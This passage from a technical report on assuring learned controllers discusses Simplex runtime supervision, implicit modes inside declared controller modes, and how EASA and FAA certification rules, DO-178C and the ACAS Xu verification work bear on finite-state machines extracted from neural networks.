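A team can also leave the network unchanged and supervise it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). Engineers have applied it to flight control and spacecraft. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler backup that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches to the backup before the network can cause harm and switches back once the system is safe and stable. The safety state in the cruise-control study has much the same role as the backup.

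The Simplex architecture makes exactly two modes explicit, "network in control" and "backup in control". The safety proof can treat the network as a source of arbitrary commands, so the network can be any size. But the decision module has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed from wherever the network has taken the vehicle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use case.

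The switch is also an indirect mode change. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the backup doesn't have to do everything the network does. A driver who doesn't notice the switch may expect the car to keep changing lanes when the backup can only brake, so the display has to show which controller is active.

Supervision can cause chattering too. Suppose the backup takes over when the gap to the car ahead drops below 60 meters, but the network normally keeps a gap of 50. The backup brakes and the gap opens, then the network takes over and closes it again. Waiting for a gap of 70 meters before returning control slows the switching. But at 65 meters, either controller may then be in charge, and the driver can't tell which from the gap alone. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant, Neural Simplex, that passes some information from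 the backup to the network to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

### Implicit modes inside declared ones

A declared mode determines what the display shows, but not everything the controller does. Suppose a designer declares two thermostat modes, Heating and Idle, and uses a recurrent network to control the heater within Heating. Training could produce the five-reading timer inside that network. After five "middle" readings, the panel would still show Heating while the heater was off. The occupant would be worse off than with no mode display, because the panel would support the false belief that the heater was on. Simplex has the same weakness on a larger scale, since its "network in control" mode can contain every implicit mode the network had before.

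The designs with simple laws are much less exposed to this. In the parking policy, the declared mode is the only memory, so two histories that end in the same mode with the same observation always lead to the same command. More capable modes can remove this advantage. Inala and colleagues suggest using small neural networks for parts of future policies, and if such a network has its own memory, the declared mode no longer summarizes the past.

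One declared mode can cover behaviors that an operator would consider different, even without extra memory. If the linear law for the middle of the Mountain Car valley were a declared mode, the display would show the same label whether the car was backing up or heading for the goal.

A team can check a declared mode with the hidden-mode test from the previous section, treating the mode label as part of the display. If the controller responds differently under the same label in a way that matters to the operator, the design needs another declared mode or less memory inside the existing one.

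## Surrogates and abstractions as certification evidence in aviation

Before an airline can fly with a learned controller, the company applying for approval has to convince an aviation authority that the controller is safe. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The applicant could include an extracted machine in its evidence. The strength of that evidence would depend on which of two purposes the machine serves, and engineers use the word "surrogate" for both.

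### Two jobs for a surrogate

A deployed surrogate is a network that runs on the aircraft and approximates a trusted table or physics model that is too big or too slow for the aircraft's computer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small example from Collins Aerospace, in which a compact network replaces a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The applicant has to show that the network stays close enough to the original wherever the aircraft will use it, or that the differences do no harm. Testing is comparatively easy because the original supplies the right answer for any input. In the 2024 issue of its AI concept paper, EASA prefers test data from real operations but allows test data for surrogate models to come entirely from "a high-fidelity model".

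An analysis surrogate replaces the network only while someone checks a property, and the aircraft then flies with the network itself. Extracted machines are normally used this way. The applicant has to show that conclusions about the machine also hold for the network, and a small average error doesn't show that. If the machine lacks even one transition, a proof that something never happens may reach a false conclusion about the network. A deployed surrogate that is badly wrong on one input in ten thousand, by contrast, gives the aircraft bad advice that often.

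EASA's exception applies to test data for deployed surrogates, so it doesn't help an applicant who wants to analyze a finite-state machine in place of a network. A passage on unsupervised learning is more relevant. It lets the applicant train a second, supervised model that "mirrors" the original and use it to help meet some of the objectives, but it sets no standard for how closely the two must match.

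### How software evidence works

DO-178C is the standard that both authorities accept for airborne software. Its levels reflect how serious the effects of a software failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Engineers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones, write code for them, and record which code implements which requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

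This measurement is useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The two-mode thermostat network is one formula with no branches, so one temperature reading runs all its code. A hand-written thermostat compares the reading with 19 and 21, and testing both outcomes of both comparisons takes at least three readings.

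A supplement, DO-333, allows mathematical analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The applicant must also justify the assumptions and show that the formal model represents the software. In ordinary avionics, the design model usually comes first, and engineers check the code against it. Extraction derives the model from finished software, so there is no approved design to check either against.

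For safety properties, an applicant could justify the machine by proving that it over-approximates the network. Agreement on tests wouldn't be enough.

DO-330 covers the tools. An applicant has to qualify a tool if its output replaces work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks that output in some other way. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level for an extraction program would depend on what the applicant does with the machine:

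| Use of the extracted machine | What an extraction error could do | Level A software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports one analysis | Hide a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Also justifies omitting other checks | Hide a fault that those checks would have found | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Flies in place of the network | Put a fault into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |

To qualify a tool, the applicant specifies the tool's requirements and shows that the tool meets them. A program that runs L\* with random tests can meet a requirement to return a machine that agrees with the network on every sequence tried, but it can't meet the requirement that matters for a proof, which is that the machine include all of the network's behavior.

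The applicant can avoid qualifying the extraction program by treating the machine it produces as a guess and qualifying a separate, much simpler checker that proves each transition. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification".

### The rules in December 2026

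Neither authority has finished rules for machine learning. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and presents it as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that responses to them were still pending in September. The proposal contains general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation.

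Until then, applicants work from the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only outside levels A and B, and only if the network learned offline from labeled examples. That excludes most of the policies discussed so far, which learned through reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

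In the 2024 issue, EASA calls formal methods promising for showing that a network is robust, but says they appear to be "limited to local evaluations", such as a proof about small changes to one input. EASA is more confident about using them to show that a network keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. This involves comparing two versions of one network, which is much easier than comparing a network with a state machine.

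Extraction is best suited to explainability. EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and certifiers from explanations for pilots and other users. Bezzecchi and colleagues list "rule extraction for neural networks" among the techniques applicants might use, and add that EASA expects extra safety measures where full insight isn't achievable. For operators, EASA's 2026 conference paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

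The FAA has taken a different approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of detailed rules. It attributes the difficulty to systems that achieve their performance "by learning rather than design". The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and with networks that stay fixed after training. According to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, responsibility "rests with the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself".

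In practice, the FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper, as they did for the Collins altitude adviser. The adviser is level D software and only makes recommendations, so it is a precedent for a deployed surrogate at the lowest level of risk, but a weak precedent for systems that steer the aircraft.

Both authorities have also helped write a joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. The first version will cover only levels C and D. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

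Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network and would rather evaluate the finished network. This should favor extraction, which works on the finished network. But the FAA's working definition of "unintended behavior" fits mode confusion poorly, because it covers only what a model does with inputs outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. The captain's altitude capture failed on an ordinary climb, well inside any such range.

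### ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is an example of a deployed surrogate that has been formally analyzed. It gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the system looks up the best advisory in tables, using the previous advisory and six variables that describe the encounter. The tables take over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. The surrogate is a set of 45 neural networks that approximates the tables in about 3 megabytes.

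The controller uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory therefore gives the controller an explicit memory with five states, though the individual networks have no memory.

Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017) argues that such testing can't show the absence of faults in networks with continuous inputs, and presents a program that proves or refutes properties of ReLU networks for whole ranges of inputs. A typical property concerns the scores a network gives the five advisories in a certain kind of encounter. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites such work as an example of verification evidence. It also requires the applicant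 to demonstrate that the formal model is valid, since such a model always involves assumptions about the network and its surroundings.

*DeepSafe* (2017) looked for small changes in the input that make one of the ACAS Xu networks produce the wrong advisory. Experts on ACAS Xu replied that the system is fairly robust and that the examples it found were border cases, not crucial ones. This is a reasonable answer if the next advisory corrects the mistake, but checking one network at a time can't show whether it does, because that depends on the system's closed-loop behavior.

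Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the closed loop of the networks and the aircraft. They rounded the system's states to a grid and worked backward from collisions to see whether any encounter could lead there. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favor the system. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also failed to prevent a collision.

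In one printed trace, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. Over eleven seconds, the distance shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet. The advisory is a weak right turn for the first nine seconds and then a strong right turn. Four different networks produce these advisories, so a property proved for any one of them covers only part of the encounter.

The analysis surrogate was useful here because it led to the discovery of real faults in the deployed surrogate. Those faults were in networks based on an early prototype, so they don't show that the current tables are unsafe.

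Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid in 2021 that keeps part of the table as a backup. A verifier checks in advance, region by region, whether the network's advice is acceptable compared with the table's. In flight, the system uses the network in regions that passed and the stored table everywhere else. Unlike most backup switching, the change need not surprise anyone, because the table and the network give the same five advisories for the same purpose. The drawback is memory use, since keeping just a tenth of the table takes about 200 megabytes, nearly 70 times as much as all the networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses two open-source relatives of the ACAS X networks as its use case, and notes that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

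The hybrid works because it can fall back on a trusted table. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no comparable fallback, so trust in a finite-state machine extracted from it can't rest on an older design.

### An argument from an extracted machine

Suppose a company applies for approval of the learned altitude-capture autopilot and submits the extracted machine, with its eight states and 48 transitions, as part of its evidence. The company might make the following claims. The verdicts on them are inferences from the current texts, not rulings by an authority.

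| Claim | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The machine led us to real faults, which we corrected | Accepted |
| The extracted modes make our test plan better | Accepted |
| The machine explains the controller to engineers | Accepted as support, if the machine is accurate |
| The machine includes everything the controller can do | Contested with proofs, refused with tests alone |
| The controller won't surprise its pilots | Contested |
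| The machine allows us to omit other tests | Refused without a proof that it is complete |
| The controller is suitable for level A or B | Refused for now |

Faults are easy to confirm, since anyone can replay a counterexample on the network. EASA already suggests using formal methods to find troublesome inputs and adding them to the training data. But the retrained network needs a new extraction, and a counterexample added to the training data can't also count as a test, because EASA wants the test data to share no points with the training data.

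EASA expects an applicant's test plan to cover all pairs of the parameters that define the operating conditions. An implicit mode isn't one of the listed parameters, so those pairs can miss it. If the applicant adds the extracted modes and the pilot's actions to the list, the pairs include turning the vertical speed wheel during ALT CAP. Authorities have little reason to object, because this only adds tests.

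EASA's definition requires an explanation to be "reliable" as well as understandable, and these requirements can conflict. An eight-state machine is easy to read, but if the company got it down to eight states by merging situations that the network treats differently, a certifier could fairly object that it doesn't reliably explain the network.

The company and the authority would disagree mainly about completeness. The company could argue that DO-178C doesn't require testing every input of conventional software, so it's unfair to require it of a network. The authority would answer that conventional software comes with other evidence. People can read the code and trace each part to a requirement, and coverage analysis shows which parts no test has reached. A network lacks this evidence, so the tests would have to be sufficient on their own.

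If the company offers a statistical guarantee based on random testing, it will bound only how often the machine disagrees with the network. EASA asks for measurable bounds on how well the network generalizes, which concern how often the network itself is wrong. Because a machine could match a faulty autopilot perfectly, a low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the network is rarely wrong.

The remaining option is to prove each transition separately. For a small network, an applicant can answer EASA's remark about local evaluations by pointing to ACAS Xu, where verifiers have checked large ranges of inputs. Proving a claim about ALT CAP alone would also be easier than proving all 48 transitions. An authority would still ask how the company knows which hidden vectors belong to that mode, and whether its model of the aircraft is right.

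The claim about pilots has a legal basis in rule 25.1302, which applies to large airplanes in the United States and Europe. The rule requires the operationally relevant behavior of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous". A search against a mental model is directly relevant to this requirement, but an authority will also want simulator trials with pilots. EUROCAE's report on human factors for AI systems, also due at the end of December 2026, was still a draft in October.

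A company could omit other tests only if it had a sound method, a justified model and qualified tools. If it has only tested its finite-state machine, it has none of these for the step from the network to the machine.

EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not relax its requirements merely because the network is one part of a larger system with other safeguards, and that the network must meet the full standard of its assigned level.

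A better reply may come from FAA-sponsored research. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that uses a camera and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centerline after touchdown. The argument has to establish three properties: "intent" (the defined behavior is what people need), "correctness" (the system implements that behavior) and "innocuity" (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm). The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit, though the study isn't FAA policy.

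An implicit mode is a good example of "anything else in the system", so extraction could contribute evidence on innocuity. But Paul and colleagues also insist that analyzing a model in isolation isn't enough for safety-critical uses. The company would have to relate its extracted state machine to the aircraft, the displays and the hazards that the safety assessment identified.

The company could avoid most of these disputes by installing the extracted state machine on the aircraft instead of the network. A table with 48 transitions is conventional software, so engineers can write a requirement for each entry and test the entry against it. If they verify the whole table this way, the extraction program needs no qualification. This is realistic for mode logic such as altitude capture, but not for a controller that reads camera images, which would still need a network to process them.
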